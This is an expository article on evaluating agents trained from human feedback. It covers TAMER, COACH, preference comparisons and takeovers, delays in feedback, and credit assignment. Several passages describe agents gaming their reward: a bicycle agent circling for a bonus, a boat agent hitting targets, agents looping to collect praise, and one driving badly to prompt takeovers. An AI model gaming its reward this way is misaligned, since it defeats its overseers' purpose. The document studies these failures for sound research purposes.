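# Evaluating agents trained by people who cannot judge their behaviour at once

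## The trainer, the agent and the feedback

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task using a person's responses to what it does. The program may steer a robot, play a game or work through a long job on a computer. The person approves or disapproves of its behaviour, picks the better of two attempts, or takes over and corrects it, and the program adjusts. Evaluating the program means finding out how good its behaviour has become. The person who taught it often cannot tell whether an action is good when the program takes it, because some actions go by too fast, some take a long time to examine, and some have effects that only show up days later.

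### Situations, actions and return

An agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that makes a series of decisions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called a state, and chooses one of the available actions. The action changes the situation, and chance usually affects the result. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some policies always choose the same action in the same situation, while others give each action a probability. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game.

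Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train agents on two small tasks, Tetris and a simulation called Mountain Car. In Tetris, the situation is the board and the falling piece, and an action is a choice of where the piece lands. In Mountain Car, a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds.

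A reward is a number that a formula, the reward function, attaches to each step. Tetris pays for each line cleared. Mountain Car charges one point per step, so a quick climb costs less than a slow one. The return is the total reward that an agent collects in an episode. Designers often count later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here G is the return, each r is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as one that arrives now. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn from such rewards by trial and error, adjusts the policy to raise its average return. The average matters because chance makes any single episode a poor guide. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, one agent happened to clear 809 lines in its ninth game, and that game alone noticeably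 raised the group's mean for that round.

All of this assumes that someone can write down the reward function. Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts a well-known failure in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a bonus for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to collect it by riding in circles without ever arriving. A person watching would have seen at once that circling was wrong.

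A person can train an agent to do a task without being able to do it themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. They also report that agents in a 2018 study by Warnell and colleagues outplayed their human trainers at an Atari video game.

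### How a person teaches

With live feedback, the trainer watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval as it does so, usually with a key press. In TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the method Knox and Stone introduced, the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that estimates how the trainer would respond to action a in situation s, and at each step it takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not add up the approval it expects in the future, as an agent working from a reward function would add up reward. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key. The method depends heavily on this assumption, which fails whenever the trainer cannot yet know those effects.

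Some other designers treat the same key press as a reward like any other. MacGlashan and colleagues, in their 2017 method COACH, treat it as a sign of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. They do so because trainers may praise a small improvement while the agent is still clumsy and stop praising it once it has become routine. Feedback that varies in this way with how well the agent has been behaving is called policy-dependent.

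A trainer can also compare two recordings of the agent and say which is better. The designers then fit a reward function that makes the trainer's choices probable, and the agent learns from it as it would from one written by hand. In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the recordings last one or two seconds, and the fitted rewards predict the trainer's choice as follows:

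P(first clip preferred) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

A and B are the total fitted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if the first clip's total is one point higher, it predicts that the trainer will prefer that clip about 73 percent of the time. The method needs few labels, since the feedback can cover as little as 1 percent of the agent's actions. Trainers also don't have to judge the agent while it is acting, but a two-second clip can't show a plan that unfolds over minutes. Rankings of whole answers serve the same purpose for language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

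The third way is a takeover, in which the trainer takes control from the agent to correct it, and the agent learns by imitating the correction. An agent that only copies an expert can drift slightly off the expert's path and soon meet situations the expert never demonstrated. Takeovers provide corrections in those situations. In one variant, Saunders and colleagues had a person block catastrophic actions, then trained a classifier on the blocked cases so that the program could do the blocking. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, describes other methods that ignore the content of the correction and train the agent to make any intervention less likely. With these methods, the agent gets the same feedback when the trainer overlooks a mistake as when there is no mistake.

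People do not always give feedback in the form that designers intended. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave people a reward signal for judging a simulated robot's past actions and found that they also used it to steer what the robot would do next. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of work on language-model agents, lists guidance given in advance as a separate type of feedback, alongside evaluation, correction and implicit feedback.

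### Training signal and measurement

A person can play two easily confused roles here. The trainer's responses are the training signal from which the agent learns its policy. Somebody also has to measure how good that policy is, and whoever does this is a judge, whether or not they also trained the agent.

In Knox and Stone's experiments, nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, all by key press. The agents never received the game's own score, but the experimenters used it to grade them. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The trainers had been told to aim for a high score, so they and the experimenters shared a standard for the policy's quality. Knox and Stone graded the agents this way partly because measuring an agent directly against the trainer's approval is, in their words, "impractical to impossible".

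*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software character that operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions, including starting a conversation topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call, and keeping quiet. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands. Over five months it took 63,123 of these actions but received only 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

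Cobot's policy moved towards what users with clear preferences rewarded, even though his average reward fell. The most active trainer, User M, liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for him chose them with probability 0.99. A rising average is the usual sign of successful learning, so anyone who used the feedback as a measurement would have concluded that Cobot was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations for the fall. Users' tastes change, so a joke they enjoyed in May may irritate them by September, and satisfied users stop giving feedback because they see no need for it.

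Isbell and colleagues checked the policy for User M against the rewards he had given. This shows that the learning worked, but not whether he still enjoyed repeated roll calls at the end. User M was also unusual, accounting for 594 of the events, while 218 of the 254 users gave 20 or fewer. For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random.

A trainer's silence is also hard to interpret. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. TAMER does not change its estimates when it receives no feedback, on the grounds that the trainer may have looked away or left. Cederborg and colleagues showed in 2015 that silence can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the instructions the trainer had received. A learning algorithm can ignore silence with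 little harm, but when a judge is silent, someone has to decide what to record in place of the missing judgement.

The two roles also require different things of a person. For TAMER to reach the right policy, the predicted approval only has to rank the available actions correctly in each situation. Two trainers who agree on the ranking produce the same policy, even if one is twice as generous. A measurement should also show how much better one policy is than another over whole episodes, and detect harm that went unnoticed during training.

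If a trainer cannot see some kind of harm, the agent gets no signal to avoid it. If the same trainer then grades the finished policy by watching it the same way, they will miss the harm again and rate the policy too highly. A task with a trustworthy score avoids the problem because a computer can do the grading, but most work that people would like to hand to agents has no such score.

### One robot, three delays

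A person might train a small wheeled robot to deliver parcels in a town. The robot plans a twenty-minute route and adjusts its speed and steering five times a second. The trainer watches through a camera and has one button for approval, one for disapproval, and a joystick for taking over.

Suppose a robot swerves too close to a pram and the trainer presses the disapproval button 0.8 seconds later. By then the robot has made four more adjustments, some of them good. The time between an action and the trainer's response to it is called reaction delay. Knox and Stone assumed that no trainer can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. Their Tetris agents acted less than once a second, so trainers could respond to individual moves. Their Mountain Car agents acted too quickly for that, and the algorithm had to spread each key press over several recent actions, a step known as credit assignment.

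A few minutes later the robot turns off the main road into a side street, which may be a short cut or a mistake. The trainer has access to everything needed to tell which, but must look at the map, check the traffic and work out how long the main road would have taken. This takes inspection time, which is the time a person needs to examine behaviour well enough to judge it.

Near the end of a delivery, a robot drops off a kerb with a jolt. The trainer approves because the parcel arrives on schedule and the box looks fine. Two days later the customer opens it and finds a broken vase. The consequence delay is the time before the effects that make an action good or bad can be seen. During those two days, even a quick and careful trainer would have approved.

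A good way to tell the delays apart is to ask what would help in each case. A slow-motion replay of the swerve removes the reaction delay. It does little for the side street, where the judge needs more minutes or a colleague to share the work. For the vase, the judge has to wait or find an early sign that stands in for the damage, such as a sensor reading of the jolt. One event can involve more than one delay. The jolt was over in a moment, and its harm took two days to surface. Slips of the finger and differences of opinion between two judges are not delays, since they would remain even if every effect were visible at once.

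Early on, Knox and Stone left for future work the tasks in which behaviour is sometimes hidden from the trainer or its results are delayed. Postponing them was reasonable then, because the agents people had been teaching since the early 2000s, including robotic dogs that learned tricks through clicker training, were simple enough to follow one action at a time. By 2026 people were giving feedback to language-model agents that run for long stretches on their own. People can no longer approve each of these agents' actions before it happens, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, find that the volume of activity makes it hard for users even to know which decisions to check.

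## What counts as the quality of a learned policy

Even a user with time to check every decision needs a standard to check it against. Trainers and researchers use four main standards. Switching from one to another can reverse the ranking of two policies even though their behaviour stays the same.

### Four yardsticks

The usual yardstick in reinforcement learning is average return under a known task reward. For a policy π (pi),

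J(π) = average of the return G over many episodes

To estimate a policy's expected return, an evaluator needs a written reward function, a discount factor γ, and enough episodes to average out chance. When nobody can write the reward function down, there is no return to compute. The choice of γ can also change which policy is best. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny task with two routes. One gives a reward of about 4 immediately and 10 a step later, and the other gives only an immediate 10. The slow route is better when γ is close to 1, where it is worth about 14, but the quick route is better when γ is below 0.6.

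Return can also favour the worse driver. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares agents and people in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. An agent trained for a million steps with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged a return of 387, against 348 for a human driver. But the human reached the destination in 97 percent of episodes and the agent in 82 percent, and the agent crashed nearly twice as often. The simulator gives one point per metre of progress and only ten points for arriving, so failing to arrive lowers the return only slightly. The agent's lead is about one standard deviation across five training runs and may be partly luck, but even so the return does not show that the human is the safer driver.

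Another yardstick is closeness to the behaviour the trainer had in mind, which researchers call the target policy:

C(π) = share of the situations the target policy would meet in which π chooses the same action

Judging a policy by its closeness to a target behaviour requires someone who can say what the target would do in each situation. Researchers often meet this requirement by giving the trainer a target, such as "walk to the house along the path". A trainer who knows the goal but not the best way to reach it cannot supply a target, and measuring closeness would then penalise an agent for finding a better way than the trainer knows.

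Shah and colleagues prove that closeness to the target policy limits how much return an agent can lose compared with the target. The loss is at most W × δ, where δ is the gap between the two policies' action probabilities and W is the largest return at stake, positive or negative. The guarantee is weak when a few steps decide everything. Peng and colleagues found that a driving agent sometimes failed to learn to accelerate at the start, although the trainer had shown it several times, because pulling away takes up so few steps. A car that matched its trainer everywhere except at the start, where it never moved, would be closer to the target than a car that took an odd route and arrived, but worse by every other measure.

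The judges' verdict on finished behaviour is the average rating they give to a sample of complete episodes, or the share of comparisons a policy wins. To collect these verdicts, an evaluator needs recordings, judges with enough time and skill, and a question that all the judges understand the same way. Evaluators cannot get verdicts when an episode takes too long to examine or nobody available has the expertise.

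Judges can notice things that the designer of a reward function forgot, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe a similar agent in a boat race, which earned the highest reward by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. Judges also care about things that don't change the result. If two cars both arrive and the slightly quicker one jerks the wheel all the way, it gets the higher return under MetaDrive's formula, which has no term for smoothness, but a passenger would rate it lower.

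The last yardstick is the outcome once consequences are in:

O(π) = average value of what has happened by time T

The evaluator has to choose the time T at which to measure the outcome, decide how to value the results, and keep records that connect each effect to the episode that caused it. The outcome is unavailable until T, and may never become available if nobody reports the damage or if somebody else handled the parcel in the meantime.

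One version of the delivery robot might take kerbs at speed, deliver 98 of 100 parcels on time and break the contents of six. Another might slow down at kerbs, deliver 90 on time and break nothing. If the reward is for punctuality, the trainer had a fast route in mind and the judges see only the camera footage, the first robot does better on all three of the earlier measures. The second may well have the better outcome, and a judge making a hindsight judgement, knowing about the breakages, could reverse the verdict they gave on the day.

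When an agent handles parcels, people ultimately care about the outcome, and the other measures are proxies that are available sooner. But human judgement may be the only measure of how well a robot has learned to dance.

### The argument from live approval

Live feedback arrives during training at no extra cost, so it is tempting to add it up and use the total as a score. The argument goes like this:

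1. A trainer approves of good actions and disapproves of bad ones.
2. The same action in the same situation draws the same response, however the agent has been behaving.
3. A good episode consists of good actions, so an evaluator can add the responses up.
4. The trainer responds about equally often to every policy.

Therefore, the policy that earns more live approval is the better policy.

The discounted sum of a trainer's rewards can measure a policy's quality in at least one case. Shah and colleagues consider a trainer who gives 1 whenever the agent does what the target policy would do and 0 otherwise. An agent that always matches the target collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, where γ is the discount factor, and each mismatch removes a term. The target policy therefore earns the highest possible total.

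But this result is of little use for comparing policies that fall short of the target. A harmless wrong turn and a swerve towards a pram each remove one term from the total, so a dangerous policy can score the same as an inefficient one. The proof also assumes that approval continues for ever. If the episode instead ends on arrival and the target policy takes three steps, that policy earns about 2.9 at γ = 0.95. An agent that endlessly alternates one correct step with one step back earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of about 10.3.

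Real trainers also give less tidy feedback than this one. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 39 people taught virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door. Most of that second group had mentioned going to the house when asked about the task beforehand, so they had probably understood it. Their approval meant only that a move was permissible, not necessarily that it was good.

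Trainers also tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed the records of 46 people who had taught Tetris and Mountain Car agents and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total. This bias does no harm if the agent only compares actions within one situation, as TAMER does, but it distorts a sum of rewards because each extra step tends to add to the total. Trainers also cannot give negative reward for damage that has not yet come to light.

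It is also unsafe to assume that trainers respond at a steady rate. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people give less feedback over time and that its quality drops as they tire. Cobot, a chat-room character, became better suited to its most active user while its average reward fell. A difference in approval between an agent's first and fifth hours therefore partly reflects the trainer's patience.

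### Why praise fades as the agent improves

The premise that the same action always draws the same response fails for a more interesting reason than tiredness. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people tended to praise a mediocre move from a dog that had been behaving badly and to scold the same move from a dog that had been behaving well. The advantage function describes this pattern:

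A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward, so V(s) is the average of the Q values in s, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action there. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than following the policy.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where the main road leads to an expected return of 10 and the side street to 4. Its behaviour after the junction stays the same during training, so these returns do not change. At first it takes the main road 20 percent of the time, which gives V = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. Training then makes it take the main road more often.

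| Chance of taking the main road | V | Advantage of main road | Advantage of side street | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 | +4.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.4 | +0.6 | −5.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −6 (never taken) | 0 |

If the trainer's feedback follows the advantage, praise for the right choice shrinks from 4.8 to zero as the robot learns to make it. A third route worth 7, which the robot has never tried, would get feedback of +1.8 at the start and −2.4 once the robot takes the main road 90 percent of the time.

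The last column poses an even bigger problem for using approval as a score. Shah and colleagues use the fact that the advantage, averaged over the agent's own choices, is always zero. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage exactly would therefore give a terrible policy and an excellent one the same expected total.

Trainers cannot follow it exactly, because they have to guess the agent's policy from what they see, and their guess may lag behind. If the trainer still expects the robot to take the main road 20 percent of the time when it already does so 90 percent of the time, average approval is 9.4 − 5.2 = 4.2. This average falls back towards zero as the trainer catches up. On this account, a burst of approval is a sign of recent improvement, and a policy that was good from the beginning would never produce one.

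The evidence for the direction of this effect is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted the dog to improve until it made no mistakes on days six and seven. Rewards for correct steps declined from day three onwards but stayed positive even when the dog was perfect, where the advantage function predicts zero. People seem to reduce their praise without stopping it, so adding up their approval gives neither a consistent count of good actions nor a clean measure of improvement.

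### Praise that pays for going in circles

Adding up responses also fails when an agent can collect praise without getting anywhere. A positive reward cycle is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it began with more reward than punishment. In the dog experiments, the cycle takes six steps. The dog goes up the path, then back through the garden to the start of the path. Trainers praise it on the path and scold it in the garden, and the praise outweighs the scolding.

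To look for such loops, Ho and colleagues showed each of the 39 trainers 24 moves, each by a different dog. The trainers responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, coded from −1 to +1. Each trainer's responses to the six moves in the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers. When one dog walked the loop on the last day of the second experiment, the average total was +0.67, and it was positive for 24 of 37 trainers.

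In the first experiment, 92 percent of the trainers said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all. Yet the trainers did not treat their own praise as something a dog might try to accumulate. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to tell the learner whether its action was right or wrong. A later paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, takes the same view.

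Knox and Stone tested what happens when an agent accumulates human approval over time. They modelled the approval of each of 19 people from the feedback those people had given while training Mountain Car agents with TAMER. New agents then learned from these models for 4,000 episodes at various values of γ, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill. At γ = 1, where future approval counts in full, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits.

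These agents earned more approval as their driving got worse. At γ = 0, the agent optimizes only for the response to its next action, and it drove well. Yet for all 19 models, predicted approval per episode was higher at γ = 1. Ranking the policies by total approval would have put them almost in reverse order of quality.

The 19 people had trained agents that considered only immediate approval, so they had no reason to guard against loops. Knox and Stone therefore ran another experiment in a small grid world, where people trained agents that already used the value of γ under test. Knox and Stone concluded from both experiments that agents should heavily discount human reward in tasks with a goal to reach. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), they found that people's mostly positive reward also causes trouble in tasks without an end, at least when the agent updates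 its estimates mainly for situations near its current one.

Takeovers can produce a similar loop. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step the trainer was in control. The policy learned nothing useful. They explain that the agent could collect the most reward by driving badly, so that the trainer would keep taking over.

An evaluator who adds up approval can favour slow or looping behaviour, even if the agent never tried to collect approval. At an average of +0.5 per step, a robot that takes 40 steps to finish earns 20 points and one that takes 20 steps earns 10. Dividing by the number of steps removes this bonus for slowness but not the bonus for loops, since a dog that paces up and down the path gets steady praise from any trainer who rewards every step on it.

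### Human time and the trainer's experience

Two policies of equal quality may have cost very different amounts of human effort. A simple measure is

quality per minute = (quality after training − quality before) ÷ minutes of human time

Quality here is scored on one of the four measures. Because early gains usually take less time than later ones, the ratio of quality to time depends on when the evaluator stops measuring. It is fairer to compare methods after the same number of minutes, or by how long each takes to reach the same standard.

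It is difficult to decide which minutes of the trainer's time to count. Peng and colleagues developed proxy value propagation (PVP), which learns from takeovers. It assigns +1 to the trainer's action and −1 to the agent's action that the trainer overrode, then spreads these values to similar stretches of driving. They measure human effort as the number of steps the trainer controlled. In MetaDrive, PVP used 14,600 such steps and a rival method, IWR, used 35,800. PVP's success rate per step of control was about 4.5 times that of IWR.

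But the trainer also has to watch while the agent drives. PVP trained for 40,000 total steps and IWR for 45,000, and measured by total steps, PVP was only about twice as efficient. The two measures differed even more in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where the trainer controlled 1,200 of 20,000 steps in a 16-minute session. If the steps were equally long, the trainer drove for about one minute and watched for fifteen.

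Choosing the finished policy also takes time. Peng and colleagues saved several versions of each agent and reported the best one, which they could identify because the simulator scored them all. A trainer without such a score would have to find the best version by watching, and that time should count toward the total. The trainer's skill matters too. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time to check them, but the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors.

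Evaluators can also ask what the training was like for the person who did it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found that most studies of interactive reinforcement learning concentrate on the algorithm's performance and neglect the trainer's experience.

Peng and colleagues asked five college students with driving licences and video game experience to rate four methods of training agents. The students first practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes in every environment with every control device. They then trained agents with the four methods in random order and rated each method from 1 to 5 on compliance, performance and stress. Compliance was whether the agent did what they intended. Performance was whether it "learns fast and performs well in terms of solving the task". Stress was how tiring the training felt, with a higher score meaning the trainer was more relaxed.

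The table shows their average ratings next to the success rates that Peng and colleagues measured when the agents drove alone in two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA.

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (high = relaxed) | Success, MetaDrive | Success, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5% | 47% |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 47% | 60% |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 14% | 40% |
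| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 86% | 73% |

Ratings like these can reveal drawbacks that success rates don't measure. HACO performed better than HG-DAgger but was much more stressful to train. HACO's policy includes random variation, and trainers made the same complaint when Peng and colleagues tried a random version of PVP, saying that the car oscillated and that they struggled to respond when it suddenly veered off. Partly for this reason, the researchers gave PVP a policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation.

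The ratings are much weaker evidence of how good the finished policies are. With five raters, PVP's lead over IWR on stress, 4.7 against 4.5, is smaller than the spread in either score. The performance question combines the speed of learning with the final result, and its example of a good agent is one that rarely needed the trainer to take over, so the answer depends partly on the training session. The raters were also the trainers, so their ratings are a poor substitute for an independent judge's. The raters ranked HACO above HG-DAgger on performance, which agrees with the success rates in MetaDrive but contradicts those in CARLA. They gave PVP 4.8 out of 5, although its agents failed to arrive in about one CARLA test in four.

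## Feedback that arrives seconds late

A rating collected after training covers the whole session, so it doesn't need to be matched to a particular second of driving. A key press is usually about one recent action, and the agent may have acted again before the press arrives.

A short delay has little effect on measurements of overall quality, because if every press in an hour comes a second late, the hour's total barely changes. The delay causes errors when an evaluator needs to know which policy a press was for. Suppose an evaluator compares two versions of the delivery robot by switching between them every ten seconds, and the trainer responds one second late. A tenth of the responses to each version then count towards the other. If the trainer's approval averages +0.6 for the better version and +0.2 for the worse one, the evaluator records 0.56 and 0.24, and the gap shrinks by a fifth.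 Switching less often reduces the error, and so does ignoring responses from the first few seconds after each switch.

A judge can replay a recording, but an agent that learns from live feedback needs a credit assignment rule to match the feedback to the earlier actions that prompted it. If the rule is bad, the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

### Sharing out one key press

Knox and Stone's solution in TAMER was to describe the trainer's delay with a probability density, which is a curve f over possible delays. The area under the curve between two delays is the probability that the trainer's delay falls between them. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, use the curve to give each recent action a weight:

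w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = t_f − t_e to t = t_f − t_s

The action started at t_s and ended at t_e, and the feedback came at t_f. If the feedback was a response to this action, the delay was between t_f − t_e and t_f − t_s. The weight is the probability of a delay in that range. Actions that started after the feedback get no weight.

The simplest density is uniform, so every delay inside some window is equally likely and every delay outside it is impossible. An action's weight is then the number of seconds it overlaps the window, divided by the window's length.

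Suppose an agent takes a new action every 0.5 seconds, and the trainer presses a key at 10.0 seconds about the action that ran from 8.5 to 9.0. The delay is then between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. With a window covering delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, that action gets 0.5 ÷ 3.8, or about 13 percent, of the weight. With a window of 0.2 to 1 second, it gets none.

| Action | Possible delay | Weight, window 0.2–4 s | Weight, window 0.2–1 s |
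|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5–10.0 s | 0–0.5 s | 8% | 37.5% |
| 9.0–9.5 s | 0.5–1.0 s | 13% | 62.5% |
| 8.5–9.0 s (the one the trainer meant) | 1.0–1.5 s | 13% | 0% |
| Five actions from 6.0 to 8.5 s | 1.5–4.0 s | 13% each | 0% |

The narrow window puts all the weight on two actions that the trainer was not responding to. If this trainer always takes more than a second, further training will not correct the mistake, because the right action never gets credit for the press it prompted. The wide window always includes the right action, but 87 percent of the weight goes to seven others.

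Repetition can sort out that mixture if the agent's behaviour is varied enough. When an action turns up in many different sequences, the feedback meant for its neighbours varies and partly cancels out, while the feedback meant for the action itself stays the same. But if the delivery robot always brakes half a second before it turns, nearly every press that credits the braking also credits the turn. A trainer who likes the braking and dislikes the turn will struggle to teach the difference with a wide window. A narrow window separates neighbouring actions better, if it is in the right place.

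TAMER's designers have used several learning rules with these weights. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes two. In the first, each action's label is its weighted share of the press. A single +1 would give the action at 8.5 seconds a label of 0.13, and any further presses within range would add to it. In the second, the agent compares the press with the weighted sum of its predictions for all the actions in the window. If it predicted 0 for all eight actions and the trainer gave +1, it would raise all eight predictions, most of all for the actions with the largest weights.

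Deep TAMER gives every action in the window the full value of the press as its target, and uses the weight to decide how much a wrong prediction counts:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Ĥ is TAMER's prediction and h is the trainer's actual response. If the same action comes up repeatedly in the same situation, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the weighted average of all the responses that fell within range. An action that gets one +1 of its own and one equally weighted −1 meant for its neighbour therefore ends up with a prediction of 0.

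An evaluator who uses Ĥ to see which actions the trainer approved of could be misled, because a prediction near zero could mean that the trainer was indifferent to an action, or that the action often occurs close to others the trainer dislikes. In the label-sharing version of TAMER, the scale of the predictions also depends on the window, since a wider window gives each action a smaller share of each press.

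### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game *Bowling*. The original TAMER used a linear formula to predict approval from a handful of features, whereas Deep TAMER uses a neural network that takes the two most recent screen images as input, 51,200 numbers in all. The researchers first trained part of the network to compress these to 100 numbers by having it reconstruct screens from random play, which left fewer parameters to learn from the trainer's feedback.

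The agent acted about 20 times a second. At each step it could move up or down, bowl, or do nothing, and once the ball was rolling, the agent could spin it either way. A window of 0.2 to 4 seconds therefore covers 76 actions. The trainers gave about one response every 25 steps, or one every 1.25 seconds, so each action fell within the windows of about three responses. The researchers also stored every response with the actions it might refer to, and the agent kept training on this store between responses.

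Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. After about seven minutes of training, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average, and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's score. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, and those agents learned nothing useful. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms also failed within the 15 minutes. Such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 on this game after days of training.

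The experiment shows that an agent can learn a lot from feedback that it matches very loosely to its actions. All nine trainers used the same window of 0.2 to 4 seconds, so the experiment does not show that this was the right one. Warnell and colleagues blame the original TAMER's failure on its linear formula, which was too simple for raw images.

Poole and Lee's review reports that Deep TAMER struggled when other researchers later tried it in more complex three-dimensional environments. The review also describes a later comparison of delay densities, in which a uniform window from 0.28 to 4 seconds worked well and a gamma density, a curve with a single hump and a long tail, did far worse. On the usual reading of the settings they list, the gamma density has an average delay of 0.56 seconds and puts only about an eighth of its weight on delays longer than a second.

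The rules of the game may explain the difference. The agent chooses where to stand and when to release the ball, but the trainer may not learn whether those choices were good until the ball nears the pins. A trainer who presses at that moment is reacting promptly to the ball, but the feedback on the release is late. If this explanation is right, the wide window worked because it covered a short consequence delay as well as the reaction delay. The review reports no direct test of this.

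### Moving the feedback back in time

MacGlashan and colleagues handled lateness differently in the version of COACH that they ran on a small wheeled robot. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The algorithm assumed that each response referred to the action from six steps earlier, a shift of 0.198 seconds, and then extended some of the credit to actions before that one. It does this with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade:

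e ← λ × e + g(t − d)

θ ← θ + η × f × e

The shift d is the assumed delay in steps, and g(t − d) is the adjustment that would make the action from d steps ago more likely. At each step, the trace e is multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and then g(t − d) is added to it. When the trainer gives feedback f, the policy's parameters θ move in the direction of the trace if f is positive and against it if f is negative. The learning rate η scales the move.

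The trainer could choose between two traces by pressing different buttons. Ordinary responses of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's credit about every 14 steps, or a little under half a second. A special response of +4 used λ = 0.9999, which halves credit in nearly four minutes, so one press could strengthen almost everything the robot had done since training began.

The +4 button made a technique from animal training possible. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. The press also rewarded the turning and approaching that came before it, so the robot learned to drive to the cylinder without the ball. The same lesson failed with TAMER and a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, as the researchers expected, because TAMER could not reward such a long history of actions. As with the robot's other lessons,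 the trainer was a co-author of the paper, so an ordinary trainer might do less well.

A fixed shift that is too long is worse than one that is too short. Take the agent that acts every half-second, with a press at 10.0 seconds about the action at 8.5 to 9.0, and set λ to 0.5. Counting only the fading, a shift of two steps lands on the right action and gives it half of the total credit. With a shift of one step, the next action gets half and the right one gets a quarter. With a shift of three steps, the right action gets nothing, because the shift has skipped past it and the trace only reaches further back. A designer who is unsure of the delay should therefore choose a shift that is too short and let the trace reach back to the right action. MacGlashan and colleagues chose 0.198 seconds, which is at the bottom of the range they give for human delay.

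Without a trace, the shift alone determines which action the feedback is assigned to. GUIDE, a later method in which the trainer signals continuously, moves the signal back by a constant amount. In this example, a shift of one second would reach 9.0, when the right action ended, and a shift of two seconds would reach 8.0, before it began.

Shah and colleagues found a separate weakness in COACH's trace. The fading factor λ sets how far back each response reaches, but COACH does not reduce the weight of updates made late in an episode. It therefore counts future reward in full, even when the task has a discount factor below 1, and may settle on the wrong policy. Their corrected version, E-COACH, clears the trace at the start of each episode, does not fade it, and multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps so far. They prove that E-COACH converges when the trainer's feedback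 follows the reward, the target policy or the advantage function. But the proof assumes that feedback applies to the current step, so it does not cover reaction delay.

### How long do trainers take?

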